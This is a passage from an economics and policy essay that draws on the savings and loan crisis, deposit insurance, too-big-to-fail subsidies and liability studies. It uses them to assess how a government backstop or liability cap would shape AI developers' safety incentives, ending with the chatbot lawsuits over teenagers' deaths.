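Unlike commercial nuclear power, the American savings and loan industry of the 1980s had both a government guarantee and weak supervision. A total of 1,043 savings and loans failed between 1986 and 1995. The cleanup cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000).

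Savings and loans, also called thrifts, took deposits from households and lent most of the money to home buyers. If a thrift failed, its owners lost their investment and a federal insurance fund repaid the depositors up to a legal limit. The crisis became a standard example of moral hazard, though economists still disagree about how much of its cost was due to deposit insurance.

### How the losses built up

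The fund charged every thrift the same rate per dollar of deposits, regardless of how it invested the money. A thrift that lent to home buyers paid the same rate as one that lent to speculative office developers. Under Merton's formula, the second thrift's guarantee was worth more because its loans were riskier, but it paid nothing extra for that guarantee.

In 1980 Congress raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Before then, a saver with $90,000 in a thrift could lose up to $50,000 if it failed, so she had a reason to check its finances. The new limit covered her whole deposit and removed that reason. Congress also phased out the ceilings on deposit interest, so a thrift that wanted to grow could offer savers higher rates, and brokers would send it deposits in bulk.

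By then the thrifts were in trouble. They had made loans lasting decades at fixed rates but had to pay savers market rates. When interest rates soared, those loans lost value. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* (1997), a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured commercial banks, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent that might be worth only $80,000 while the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000. The industry's tangible capital, roughly the owners' stake without intangible assets such as goodwill, fell from $32 billion in 1980 to $4 billion in 1982, or from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent. About two-thirds of all thrifts were insolvent at market prices, according to *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* (Brewer and Mondschean, 1992).

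Congress hoped thrifts could recover by earning more, so in 1982 it gave them wider investment powers. It also removed the limit on how much they could lend against a property, which let them lend a developer a project's entire appraised value. Some thrifts invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks risky loans for land and construction were probably the main cause of later failures. These loans could look profitable from the first day. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might receive a loan of $1.28 million, out of which the thrift paid itself $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The thrift could book the fee as income before the developer had repaid anything.

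Regulators meanwhile let insolvent thrifts stay open. At the end of 1982 there were 415, with $220 billion in assets. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion. Many officials believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem. Regulators cut the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent, with even lower requirements for new thrifts. They also let thrifts spread some losses over ten years. A new owner could put in $2 million and control $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

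Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew this way, from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. It failed in March 1984.

### Why an owner with nothing left to lose gambles

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million but its loans are worth only $90 million. If it closed today, its owners would get nothing. They can keep the money in safe loans, which will still be worth $90 million next year, or put it into a property development. The development has a 1 in 5 chance of being worth $115 million and a 4 in 5 chance of being worth $70 million. It is a bad investment, worth $79 million on average.

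A second thrift has the same $90 million in loans but owes its depositors only $60 million. The average results for the two thrifts, ignoring interest, are as follows.

| | Safe loans | Property development |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the investment | $90 million | $79 million |
| Left for owners who owe $100 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| Insurance fund's cost at that thrift | $10 million | $24 million |
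| Left for owners who owe $60 million | $30 million | $19 million |

The owners of the insolvent thrift choose the development because they keep $15 million if it succeeds, while the fund bears the extra loss if it fails. The other thrift's owners would bear the whole $11 million expected loss, so they stay with the safe loans, even though the same insurance covers their depositors. With these invented odds, owners prefer the safe loans once their capital exceeds $6.25 million, or about 7 percent of assets.

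Uninsured depositors would have pulled their money out of the first thrift long before this point, but because its deposits are insured, it can raise more by offering a higher interest rate. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Brewer and Mondschean recount that several economists, including Edward Kane, who wrote *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989), blamed the size of the bill on moral hazard and on the failure to close insolvent thrifts.

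The thrifts that gambled also put pressure on careful competitors. In Texas, where insolvent thrifts were bidding for deposits, even healthy banks had to pay savers about half a percentage point more than they would have elsewhere. According to the FDIC, banks also copied the thrifts' loose lending terms to keep their customers. Critics of an AI backstop worry about a similar race.

### Which thrifts took the risks

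If Kane is right, risky investments should have benefited the owners of thrifts with little capital, but not the owners of other thrifts. Brewer and Mondschean tested this using the share prices of 75 thrifts between 1987 and 1989, which they divided by whether tangible capital was above or below 3 percent of assets. Share prices rose when a thrift in the lower group bought more junk bonds (high-interest debt from companies with a substantial risk of default), but showed no significant change when a better capitalized thrift did. *An Empirical Test of the Incentive Effects of Deposit Insurance* (1994) reports the same pattern.

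An earlier study by Brewer covered 63 thrifts from 1981 to 1987. Shares in the thrifts most likely to fail rose when those thrifts moved from home loans into commercial property and land development, while shares in the safest thrifts did not respond. The riskier group already had less capital in 1984, before it made most of these investments, which supports the view that low capital led to the risk-taking.

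Savers with deposits above the insured limit also demanded higher interest rates from thrifts that held junk bonds or land development loans, so at least the people who could lose money saw the danger at the time.

These studies show that shareholders of weak thrifts gained from risk, but not how much extra risk the thrifts took as a result. In the study of 63 thrifts, the high-risk and low-risk groups invested fairly similarly. At the end of 1987, the high-risk thrifts had 33 percent of assets in home loans and 3.7 percent in land development loans, compared with 37 percent and 2.7 percent at the low-risk thrifts.

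A policy change in 1989 gives a more direct test of behavior. Until then, the insurance fund sometimes gave failing thrifts money to stay open. The agency that replaced it could at first only sell or liquidate them. *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (Sharma, 2022) compares thrifts that had shareholders with mutual thrifts, whose depositor-owners had little to gain from risk. After the rescues stopped, the thrifts with shareholders moved money into safer securities and cut loans for apartment buildings. The paper estimates that they would have lent $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities if rescues had remained possible.

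Those are small amounts in an industry with $1.25 trillion of assets, and the same thrifts slightly increased their construction lending. The capital results are awkward too, because after 1989 the shareholder-owned thrifts with more capital took somewhat more risk. Still, thrift owners seem to have become a little more careful when the government stopped rescuing their companies, even though it kept insuring their depositors.

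Evidence from banks suggests that owners with little left to lose gamble less often than Kane's account might imply. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, studied the periods 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014 and found that distressed banks on average reduced both their borrowing and their risk. A distressed bank may hold back because it has a valuable business to save, its managers want to keep their jobs, or a regulator is watching it closely. But the average could hide a minority that gambled, and a few hundred such banks could produce an enormous bill.

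### How much of the bill was due to insurance

High interest rates caused the first losses, and would have done so under any system of insurance. But closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, about a sixth of the final cost, which government auditors put at $160 billion (slightly more than Curry and Shibut's figure). Lower rates also returned many traditional thrifts to profit in 1983. Interest rates therefore better explain why so many owners had no equity left to lose than why the final cost was so high.

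Delayed closure accounts for much more. According to Brewer and Mondschean, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that over half of a $127 billion bill came from failing to close thrifts in the year they first became insolvent. This explanation partly overlaps with the insurance one, because insolvent thrifts could stay open only as long as depositors felt safe leaving their money there. But some of the cost of delay did not come from gambling, since a thrift that earned 8 percent on its mortgages and paid 10 percent on its deposits lost money every day it stayed open.

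The property collapse was concentrated in the Southwest. Oil prices fell sharply in 1986, the year Congress withdrew tax breaks for commercial real estate. At the end of 1987, Texas accounted for 62 percent of the losses at unprofitable thrifts nationwide. Even prudent lenders in Texas would have lost money, and many commercial banks there also failed. But Texas thrifts had more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985, and the deposits they attracted helped pay for overbuilding. Deposit insurance was therefore partly to blame for how far property prices fell and for how badly the thrifts were exposed.

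Fraud is the hardest cause to measure. The FDIC describes owners who reported high income on construction loans while draining their thrifts through dividends and salaries, but concludes that fraud was not pervasive at most thrifts. Theft is not a result of moral hazard in the usual sense, but flat-rate insurance helped thieves because depositors had no reason to ask where the money was going.

The best reason not to blame deposit insurance alone is the record of mutual savings banks, which were also federally insured and suffered from the same rise in interest rates, but whose failures cost far less. Their insurer, the FDIC, had enough money to close failing banks and restricted the growth of others it allowed to stay open. This is the FDIC's assessment of its own work, but the National Commission that investigated the crisis also thought its approach more successful. Flat-rate insurance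 looks like a necessary part of the thrift disaster, but the disaster also required owners of insolvent thrifts, new ways for them to take risks, and regulators who did not stop them. Nobody can say precisely how much of the cost was due to insurance, because each of these causes made the others more expensive.

### A cleaner test from the early twentieth century

Eight states introduced deposit insurance between 1908 and 1918, before the federal government did. It covered state-chartered banks, but nationally chartered banks could not join, even in the same town. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses this difference to separate the effect of insurance from everything else that was happening to banks.

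They collected records from 1900 to 1920 for about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks. They measured how insured banks changed once insurance began, then subtracted the change at national banks in the same state. This removed the effect of anything that helped or hurt all the banks in a state, such as a good harvest. They then subtracted the gap that opened between state and national banks in nearby places without insurance, to remove the effect of anything that affected state-chartered banks across the region.

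Insurance raised an insured bank's deposits by about 31 percent and its loans by about 25 percent. Its cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets, and its capital by 2.6 points, so it had less to absorb losses with. A delay in South Dakota provided an accidental check on the method. The state passed an insurance law in 1909, but the insurance did not take effect until 1916, after a second law, and its state banks pulled ahead only then.

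Savers also stopped paying much attention to risk. Deposits at uninsured banks grew faster when the bank had more capital and fewer loans relative to its assets, but these differences mattered much less at insured banks.

Most of the growth in deposits and loans came in counties whose crops had risen in price during the First World War. Insured banks there lent heavily to farmers, in effect betting that prices would stay high. When prices collapsed after 1920, the insurance systems failed too, and depositors lost money in every state except Texas. Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that deposit insurance can seem cheap until banks see an attractive opportunity to take risks.

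These banks still had substantial capital when they took the extra risk. In 1920, insured banks in Kansas had capital worth about 13 percent of their assets, compared with 0.5 percent for thrifts in 1982. Underpriced insurance can therefore lead even owners with plenty to lose to take more risk, partly by letting their capital run down. Low capital may be a result of such insurance as well as a reason it becomes dangerous.

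Aldunate (2019), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures*, studied the same eight states with a similar method but found no overall effect of insurance on risk-taking or failures, although insured banks attracted more deposits and paid less for them. Calomiris and Jaremski had criticized an earlier draft for comparing only three pairs of states, one year before insurance and one year after. The published article uses all eight states, so that criticism may no longer apply.

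*Deposit Insurance and the Composition of Bank Suspensions in Developing Economies* (Chung and Richardson, 2006) suggests how insurance could change behavior without raising the total number of failures. The paper uses Federal Reserve records of why banks closed in the 1920s. In typical years, insurance reduced closures from runs and increased closures from mismanagement by about the same amount. In the next-to-last year of each state's insurance system, failures rose too high for the system to survive.

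An AI backstop would lack most of this offsetting benefit. Promising to repay depositors can prevent a bank failure by preventing a run, but promising to compensate a hospital does not stop an AI agent from corrupting its records.

### Charging for risk after 1991

The FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 required the FDIC, which by then insured thrifts as well as banks, to charge riskier institutions higher premiums. It also required regulators to intervene as an institution's capital fell, and generally to close it soon after its tangible capital dropped to 2 percent of assets. Owners would then have less time to gamble and would still have some capital to lose when regulators intervened.

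Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks reduced their borrowing more after the act, but either the new premiums or the threat of early closure could have caused this. For about a decade from 1996, banks in the safest category paid no premiums because the insurance fund had reached its target. More than nine in ten banks were in that category, and a bank could take somewhat more risk without leaving it or paying more. An AI backstop could run into the same political problem after several years without a disaster, when developers would have a good case that the fund already held enough money.

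### What AI developers have in common with thrifts

The thrifts did so much damage because they combined low capital with insurance premiums that did not reflect their risk. If the government charged every AI developer the same fee, a well-funded developer such as Anthropic might also get cover that was not priced for risk. But Anthropic has roughly $210 billion in cash after its share offering, so its owners would have a great deal to lose from a disaster, like the owners of the thrift that owed only $60 million.

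That is reassuring only if the backstop has no liability cap. Deposit insurance covered losses only after a thrift's owners had lost their capital, so in the terms of the earlier table it was a public payment without a cap. A $15 billion cap would start protecting Anthropic's owners while they still had nearly all of their money. Losses above the cap would cost them nothing, as further losses cost the owners of an insolvent thrift nothing, so a cap can give a rich company some of the same incentives as an insolvent one.

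A start-up with $2 billion is closer to the insolvent thrift, especially if it will run out of cash in six months unless its next model impresses investors. Releasing the model before finishing the safety tests could be its best chance of survival. It has this incentive whether or not the government pays victims.

However, the start-up cannot raise money as easily as the thrift could. Empire Savings could grow more than twentyfold in two years because insured savers did not care what it did with their deposits. People who invest in an AI start-up lose their money if it fails, and a fund for accident victims would not change that. A government guarantee of the start-up's loans would be much more like deposit insurance, because lenders could ignore the risk.

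A rich developer can also become poor, as Anthropic might if its revenue fell far short of its commitments. Covering a company on unchanged terms is most dangerous when it is close to failing and has one last model to release. Regulators must now act when a bank's capital runs low, and an AI backstop would need a similar rule.

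## Too-big-to-fail guarantees and the risks large banks take

Federal law insures bank deposits up to a limit, but not the bonds that big banks sell to investors. Before 2008, investors still lent to the biggest banks at very low interest rates, partly because they expected the government to rescue any bank whose failure would badly damage the economy. Investors and regulators call such a bank too big to fail. The banks paid nothing for this unwritten guarantee, so its whole value was an implicit subsidy.

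If AI developers come to expect a government rescue that no law promises, as large banks have, the banks' history is the best available guide to how much that expectation is worth and how it changes behavior.

### How the guarantee lowers borrowing costs

A bank's spread is the interest it pays above the riskless rate, and it has to cover what lenders expect to lose. Staff at the International Monetary Fund gave a formula for it in IMF (2014):

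spread = q × (p × S + (1 − p) × L)

Here q is the chance that the bank gets into serious trouble within a year, and p is the chance that the government then rescues it. Lenders lose a share S of their money if there is a rescue and a larger share L if there isn't.

Suppose a bank has a 0.5 percent chance of getting into trouble in a given year, and its lenders would then lose 60 percent of their money without a rescue and nothing with one. If lenders expect no rescue, they charge an extra 0.3 percentage points of interest to cover their expected losses. If they think a rescue has a 50 percent chance, they charge only an extra 0.15 points, which saves a bank that owes $1 trillion $1.5 billion a year.

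In a crisis, the chance that the bank gets into trouble might rise to 4 percent, and the chance that the government would then rescue it to 80 percent. The spread would be 240 basis points if nobody expected a rescue, but the guarantee cuts it to 48, which saves the bank $19.2 billion a year. Most of the increase in savings comes from the greater danger that the bank will need rescuing, and the rest from lenders' greater confidence that the government will act.

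That confidence can disappear quickly. The IMF's estimate of the subsidy to American investment banks rose after the government supported the sale of Bear Stearns in March 2008, but fell to zero in the month after Lehman Brothers collapsed that September.

### Three ways to measure the subsidy

The simplest method is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, did this in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It estimated how much less a bank with $1 trillion of assets paid on its bonds than a bank with $10 billion, after adjusting for credit risk, how easily investors could resell the bonds, and other differences. Economists disagree about how to make these adjustments, so GAO ran 42 versions of the comparison for each year from 2006 to 2013.

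Estimates of the subsidy depend heavily on how they adjust for differences between banks. In the IMF's unadjusted comparison, large American banks paid more to borrow than other banks for most of the decade before 2014, and people in the industry have cited results like this as proof that the subsidy is negligible. But large banks tended to have more debt relative to their capital. When the IMF compared them only with banks that had borrowed about as heavily, the large banks paid less.

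Moral hazard can also hide the subsidy. Suppose the guarantee leads the bank in the first example to double its chance of trouble to 1 percent. With an even chance of rescue, it pays 30 basis points, the same as a careful bank with no guarantee. Comparing what the two banks pay would show no subsidy, although the government is covering half of the lenders' expected losses.

A second method uses credit ratings. Agencies such as Fitch grade a bank's finances without government help, then judge how much help it could expect. Economists estimate how far that expected help raises the bank's overall rating, then use the past relationship between ratings and bond yields to estimate how much interest it saves the bank. But the agencies can be slow to revise their views, and they disagree. In November 2013, Moody's removed its allowance for government support from its ratings of eight large American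 bank holding companies, while Standard & Poor's still hadn't changed its own by June 2014. Large investors also told GAO that they relied mainly on their own judgment.

The third method builds on Merton's work on options. The IMF compared each bank's share price with the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the bank fails to repay its bonds. Both prices reflect the chance that the bank gets into trouble. But if investors expect a rescue that repays lenders and leaves shareholders with nothing, only the swap becomes cheaper. The IMF therefore used the share price alone to calculate what the swap would cost without a guarantee, and treated any discount from that price as the guarantee's value. This underestimates the value if investors expect the government to help shareholders as well, as it did to some extent in the crisis.

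Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, looked directly for government help to bank shareholders. An investor who fears a banking crash can buy a put option on each bank's shares or a single put option on an index of financial shares. The separate options cost more because they also pay out when one bank crashes alone. Bank shares fall together in a crisis, so the price gap should shrink, but it grew from at most 3.3 cents per dollar of cover between 2003 and 2007 to 12.4 cents in March 2009.

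Kelly and colleagues concluded that insurance against a general collapse was cheap because investors expected the government to stop the whole sector from collapsing, but not to save every bank in it. As evidence, they found that the gap widened by an average of 31 percent in the five days after official announcements that made a rescue more likely, and narrowed by 38 percent after announcements that made one less likely. They also found that trading costs, the ban on short selling and growing fear among investors could not explain the gap.

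### Why the estimates differ so much

The table gives the main estimates of how much less large banks paid to borrow.

| Estimate | Banks and year | Saving in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, bond comparison | American, 2008 | 17 to 630 |
| GAO, bond comparison | American, 2009 | 30 to 628 |
| GAO, bond comparison | American, 2013 | Between a saving of 196 and an extra cost of 63 |
| IMF, ratings | American, 2013 | About 15 |
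| IMF, default swaps | American, 2013 | About 15 |
| IMF, ratings | Euro area, 2013 | About 60 |
| IMF, default swaps | Euro area, 2013 | About 90 |

Much of GAO's range for 2013 comes from how it defined a large bank. When it counted banks with more than $50 billion of assets as large, they saved between 161 and 196 basis points. When it measured size by total assets, with no cutoff, the $1 trillion bank paid 23 to 59 basis points more than the small one. Large banks paid more in 30 of the 42 versions for 2013.

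Even so, the guarantee may still have existed. GAO also estimated what each bank would have paid to borrow in 2013 if credit risk had been as high as in 2008, and most versions of the estimate again showed an advantage for large banks. One corporate treasurer similarly said that government support hardly mattered to her company in normal times, but that in a strained market the company might withdraw deposits from regional banks it thought the government would let fail.

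Converting basis points into dollars adds uncertainty. The IMF put the subsidy to the most important American banks at $15 billion to $70 billion in 2011–12. Both ends of that range use the same credit ratings but different estimates of how much a better rating lowers interest costs. For the euro area, the range was $90 billion to $300 billion. Kelly and colleagues' figure for American banks is much higher, averaging $282 billion between January 2003 and June 2009, but it measures protection for shareholders rather than savings on debt.

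Bednarek and Roling (2021), in *Analysing funding costs advantages using European primary market bond yield spreads*, examined about 75,000 bonds that banks in 28 European countries issued between 2000 and 2019. They found no evidence that the most important banks borrowed more cheaply, even after adjusting for credit risk. The sample includes relatively few bonds from important banks before 2008, so it is less useful for judging the guarantee at its strongest. Because the study compares bonds, any risk its adjustments missed could also hide a subsidy.

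A subsidy clearly existed in the United States during the crisis, since GAO found one in both 2008 and 2009 in all 42 versions of its analysis. Its size in calm years is much less certain.

### Whether the guarantee has shrunk

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made large banks hold more capital and created ways to close a failing bank at its lenders' expense. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that the biggest American banks then paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt, such as bonds, at a given risk of insolvency. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), market prices before the crisis implied about a 5 percent chance that the government would let one of these banks fail, compared with about 10 percent afterward and eventually as high as 20 percent.

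A rescue remained very likely, at about 87 percent on average. If rescued lenders lose nothing, the spread depends only on the chance that no rescue comes. Raising that chance from 5 to 13 percent multiplies the spread by 2.6, which is close to the increase that Berndt and colleagues found. Lenders can therefore demand a much higher spread even when they think a rescue is the most likely outcome.

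The probabilities are not very reliable. *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie 2020) reported from an earlier draft of the same research that the chance of a rescue had fallen from 65 percent to about 20 percent, which made a rescue unlikely. In the published version, a rescue was still likely. It is safer to conclude only that the chance fell, since both versions found a decline.

The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) found that the funding advantages of banks around the world had fallen since 2012 but were still at least as large as before the crisis, and that they tended to grow again during the pandemic. This finding and the seemingly contrary one from Berndt and colleagues can both be right, because the subsidy depends on the chance of trouble as well as the chance of rescue. Before 2007, investors thought large banks were in almost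 no danger. They now take that danger seriously, so a less certain rescue can be worth as much to them as a near-certain one was then.

### Whether guaranteed banks took more risk

A guarantee can lead a bank's owners to take more risk, as deposit insurance did at some thrifts. It can also make them more careful, because it lowers the bank's borrowing costs and so raises the future profits they would lose if the bank failed.

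Suppose a gamble would earn the owners $700 million but add 10 percentage points to the chance that the bank fails. If the bank is worth $5 billion to them, the added risk costs them $500 million on average, so they take the gamble. If a guarantee raises the bank's value to $10 billion, the same risk costs them $1 billion, so they refuse. *Bank Bailouts* (Cordella and Levy Yeyati, 2003) calls this the value effect and shows in a theoretical model that it can outweigh moral hazard if the government commits to rescuing banks only when the whole economy is in trouble.

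The debt subsidy may have accounted for about 31 percent of the biggest American banks' share value before the crisis, according to the draft that Duffie described. But this value makes owners more careful only if they expect to lose it when the bank fails. Duffie notes that rescues generally wiped out shareholders, whereas Kelly and colleagues found that shareholders had expected substantial protection.

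The best-known evidence for moral hazard comes from Germany, where a legal dispute with the European Commission led to a decision in 2001 to remove public guarantees on the debts of local savings banks. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compares the savings banks' lending before and after the decision, using other German banks that had never had the guarantee as a control group. The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers and charged the remaining ones more. The control group did not make the same changes, and the effect was larger at savings banks that had benefited more from the guarantee.

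This is better evidence than a comparison of large and small banks, because size can affect risk for many other reasons. (Such comparisons disagree in any case. The IMF cites an American study in which bigger banks took more risk and a British one in which they did not.)

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, studied a large sample of banks in rich countries and reached a different conclusion. They used credit ratings to judge which banks could expect a rescue. Banks with a guarantee took no more risk than others unless the state owned them, but their unprotected competitors took considerably more. One explanation is that guaranteed banks borrow cheaply and can undercut their rivals, which leaves the rivals with smaller profits to protect and more reason to gamble.

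The two studies are more consistent than they appear, because local governments own most German savings banks. These banks responded to losing the guarantee as the second study would predict for publicly owned banks. Their response is weaker evidence about a private company whose shareholders want to keep a valuable business.

Guarantees may affect how much business banks do more than how risky that business is. Duffie observes that the largest American banks grew rapidly before the crisis, helped by subsidized borrowing, and became much less eager to grow once the subsidy shrank. The Financial Stability Board found that systemically important banks increased their capital more than other banks did, while their lending as a share of assets changed much as other banks' did. New capital rules came in at the same time as the new procedures for closing banks, so neither trend isolates the effect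 of the guarantee.

### Lenders, victims and the rescue of AI companies

Too-big-to-fail guarantees protect a bank's creditors, whereas a loss backstop pays victims, so an AI developer's lenders would still have a reason to monitor the developer. A liability cap weakens that reason, because lenders and victims compete for the same money in bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has $40 billion of assets, owes $30 billion in unsecured debt, and causes $100 billion of damage. Its lenders would recover about $9 billion without a cap, but all $30 billion if liability were capped at $10 billion. For the lenders, the cap works much like a guarantee of the developer's debt. If only the largest developers benefited, the cap could also put smaller rivals under the kind of pressure that unprotected banks seem to have faced.

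In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop for financing data centers, not for paying for accidents. She cited AI's importance to the economy and competition with China, according to the Open Markets Institute, and retreated after a public outcry. Sam Altman also backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said there would be no bailout. Weeks later, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession." He did not promise a rescue, but investors hoping for one could have taken some comfort from his statement.

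In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes, because the impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing their support. He doubts a rescue was ever likely, because OpenAI employs few people, other companies could use its data centers, and the industry is unpopular.

Option prices can show whether investors expect a government rescue. Technology shares crashed between 2000 and 2002 about as badly as financial shares did later, but Kelly and colleagues found no sign in option prices that investors had expected the government to step in. That is some evidence against a general belief that Washington rescues technology companies, but the industry now matters far more to the stock market. The eight largest American technology companies made up 36 percent of the S&P 500 in March 2026, compared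 with 15 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom. A negative result from the same test on AI shares today would need careful interpretation, since the gap in bank options was also small until the crisis began.

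## Whether AI developers change their safety decisions when liability changes

A liability cap can make a developer less careful only if the prospect of damages was making it more careful. No study seems to have measured whether that prospect affects AI developers. The best evidence comes from industries in which a court or legislature changed the potential liability of some companies but not of similar ones.

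### Polluters and oil drillers

In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder for the government to make a parent company pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic waste. Some federal appeals courts had been holding a parent responsible if it had the power to control the subsidiary. The justices ruled that a parent was responsible only if it had run the polluting plant itself. Other appeals courts already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little for plants in their regions.

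*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2021) used those plants as a comparison group. It compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. Over five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others did. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the companies had reduced their level of care but not their level of activity.

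The ruling worked much like a liability cap, because a parent company now usually owed no more than the value of its subsidiary. Cleanups cost $43 million on average, and a few cost billions. The extra pollution came mostly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, whose parents were the most likely to have paid under the old rule. It also came from companies that paid their executives more when the share price was volatile. Investors seem to have noticed the protection, since Akey and Appel found that shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1 percent around the time the court heard arguments.

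An effect of 5 to 9 percent is much smaller than the earlier arithmetic might suggest. With the invented odds, a $15 billion cap cut by more than 90 percent the amount the trillion-dollar company should pay to halve its risk. Polluters still had regulators and neighbors to worry about, and so do AI developers, to some extent. But when the potential damage is huge, even a small increase in risk is expensive. If a cap raised that company's yearly chance of disaster from 1 percent to between 1.05 and 1.09 percent, the expected damage would rise by $136 million to $245 million a year.

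In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy private coverage for environmental damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Insurers charged more to producers with weak finances or a bad safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded. Small producers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules, while large ones did not change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small producers cut output, and those with the worst records left the business. An earlier draft of Boomhower's paper reported that about 6 percent of producers left immediately and that the smallest four-fifths of those remaining cut oil production by about 4 percent.

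So liability changed both how carefully small drillers worked and how much they drilled, once they could no longer escape it through bankruptcy. For AI, this evidence applies more to the start-up with $2 billion than to Google. A liability cap mainly relieves companies that could have paid in full, and the pollution study is closer to their situation.

Companies can also get rid of a liability by selling it to someone who can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American oil and gas wells often pass to low-revenue companies, and that the wells are then less likely to be plugged. A developer that moved its riskiest work into a thinly funded subsidiary would be doing something similar.

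### Medical devices

Liability can also drive companies out of a business that society wants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had plenty of money. Suppliers earned very little from implants, so several stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that implant patents then fell 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. The comparison left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have explained a decline. American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The paper estimated that the lost devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year. Congress exempted the suppliers from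 liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Defenders of a cap can fairly cite this example, because a frontier developer that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and game studios might stop selling to hospitals if they produced most of the lawsuits. But the 1998 law protected only suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. DuPont could do little to make a jaw joint safer, whereas an AI developer designs the model and decides how long to test it.

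The effect looks different when patients sue the company that made the device. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it became about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for new devices of the same type. Its other products did not suffer, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices it introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared to be safer. The data didn't show how often doctors used each device, so this finding relies on the number of reported injuries and deaths and on their share of all reported problems. The companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which is consistent with the finding.

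This is roughly what supporters of AI liability hope for. But the device makers were responding to lawsuits over past injuries, while a cap concerns a catastrophe that may never happen.

### Chatbots and young users

AI companies have faced similar lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, and in October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. The following sequence comes from court filings and the companies' announcements.

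| Legal or political event | What the company did |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2024: Garcia sues | The same day, Character.AI announces changes to its models for minors and a notice after an hour of use |
| December 9 to 12, 2024: two Texas families sue, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | December 12: Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
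| August 26, 2025: the Raines sue | The same day, OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls, which it launches on September 29 |
| September 11 to October 28, 2025: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions both companies, California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | October 29: Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 |

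The dates alone make lawsuits look more effective than they may have been. Safety features take time to build, so the companies must have begun some of this work earlier. OpenAI announced break reminders and work on detecting distress on August 4, three weeks before the Raines sued. A lawsuit over a child's death also brings terrible publicity on the day the family files it, long before any court awards damages.

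In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and treated Character.AI's app as a product for some of them. The ruling made a large award more likely without a new scandal, which helps separate the effect of liability from that of publicity. The company made its most drastic change five months later, after the FTC and legislators had intervened, and its announcement cited news reports and regulators' questions. That suggests regulation and publicity mattered more than the ruling, though one case isn't enough to be sure.

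The causes are also hard to separate because the lawsuits helped bring about the regulation. Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and their complaints gave officials detailed transcripts. A law blocking the lawsuits might also have delayed the regulation. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided how careful a chatbot company has to be.

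A cap in the billions would have changed none of this, because each of these families was suing over a single death. It would affect only disasters that produce enormous claims, which companies have the least experience of being sued over. Parents can also stop their children from using a chatbot they distrust, and the company then loses customers. Trout argues that market forces like this reinforce liability when a product harms its own buyers, but put much less pressure on companies when the victims are strangers.

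### Developers' behavior on catastrophic risk

Anthropic's share filing shows that its lawyers take catastrophic liability seriously, but not that its engineers test models for longer as a result. Companies try to list every risk in such filings, partly because investors can sue over one they left out.

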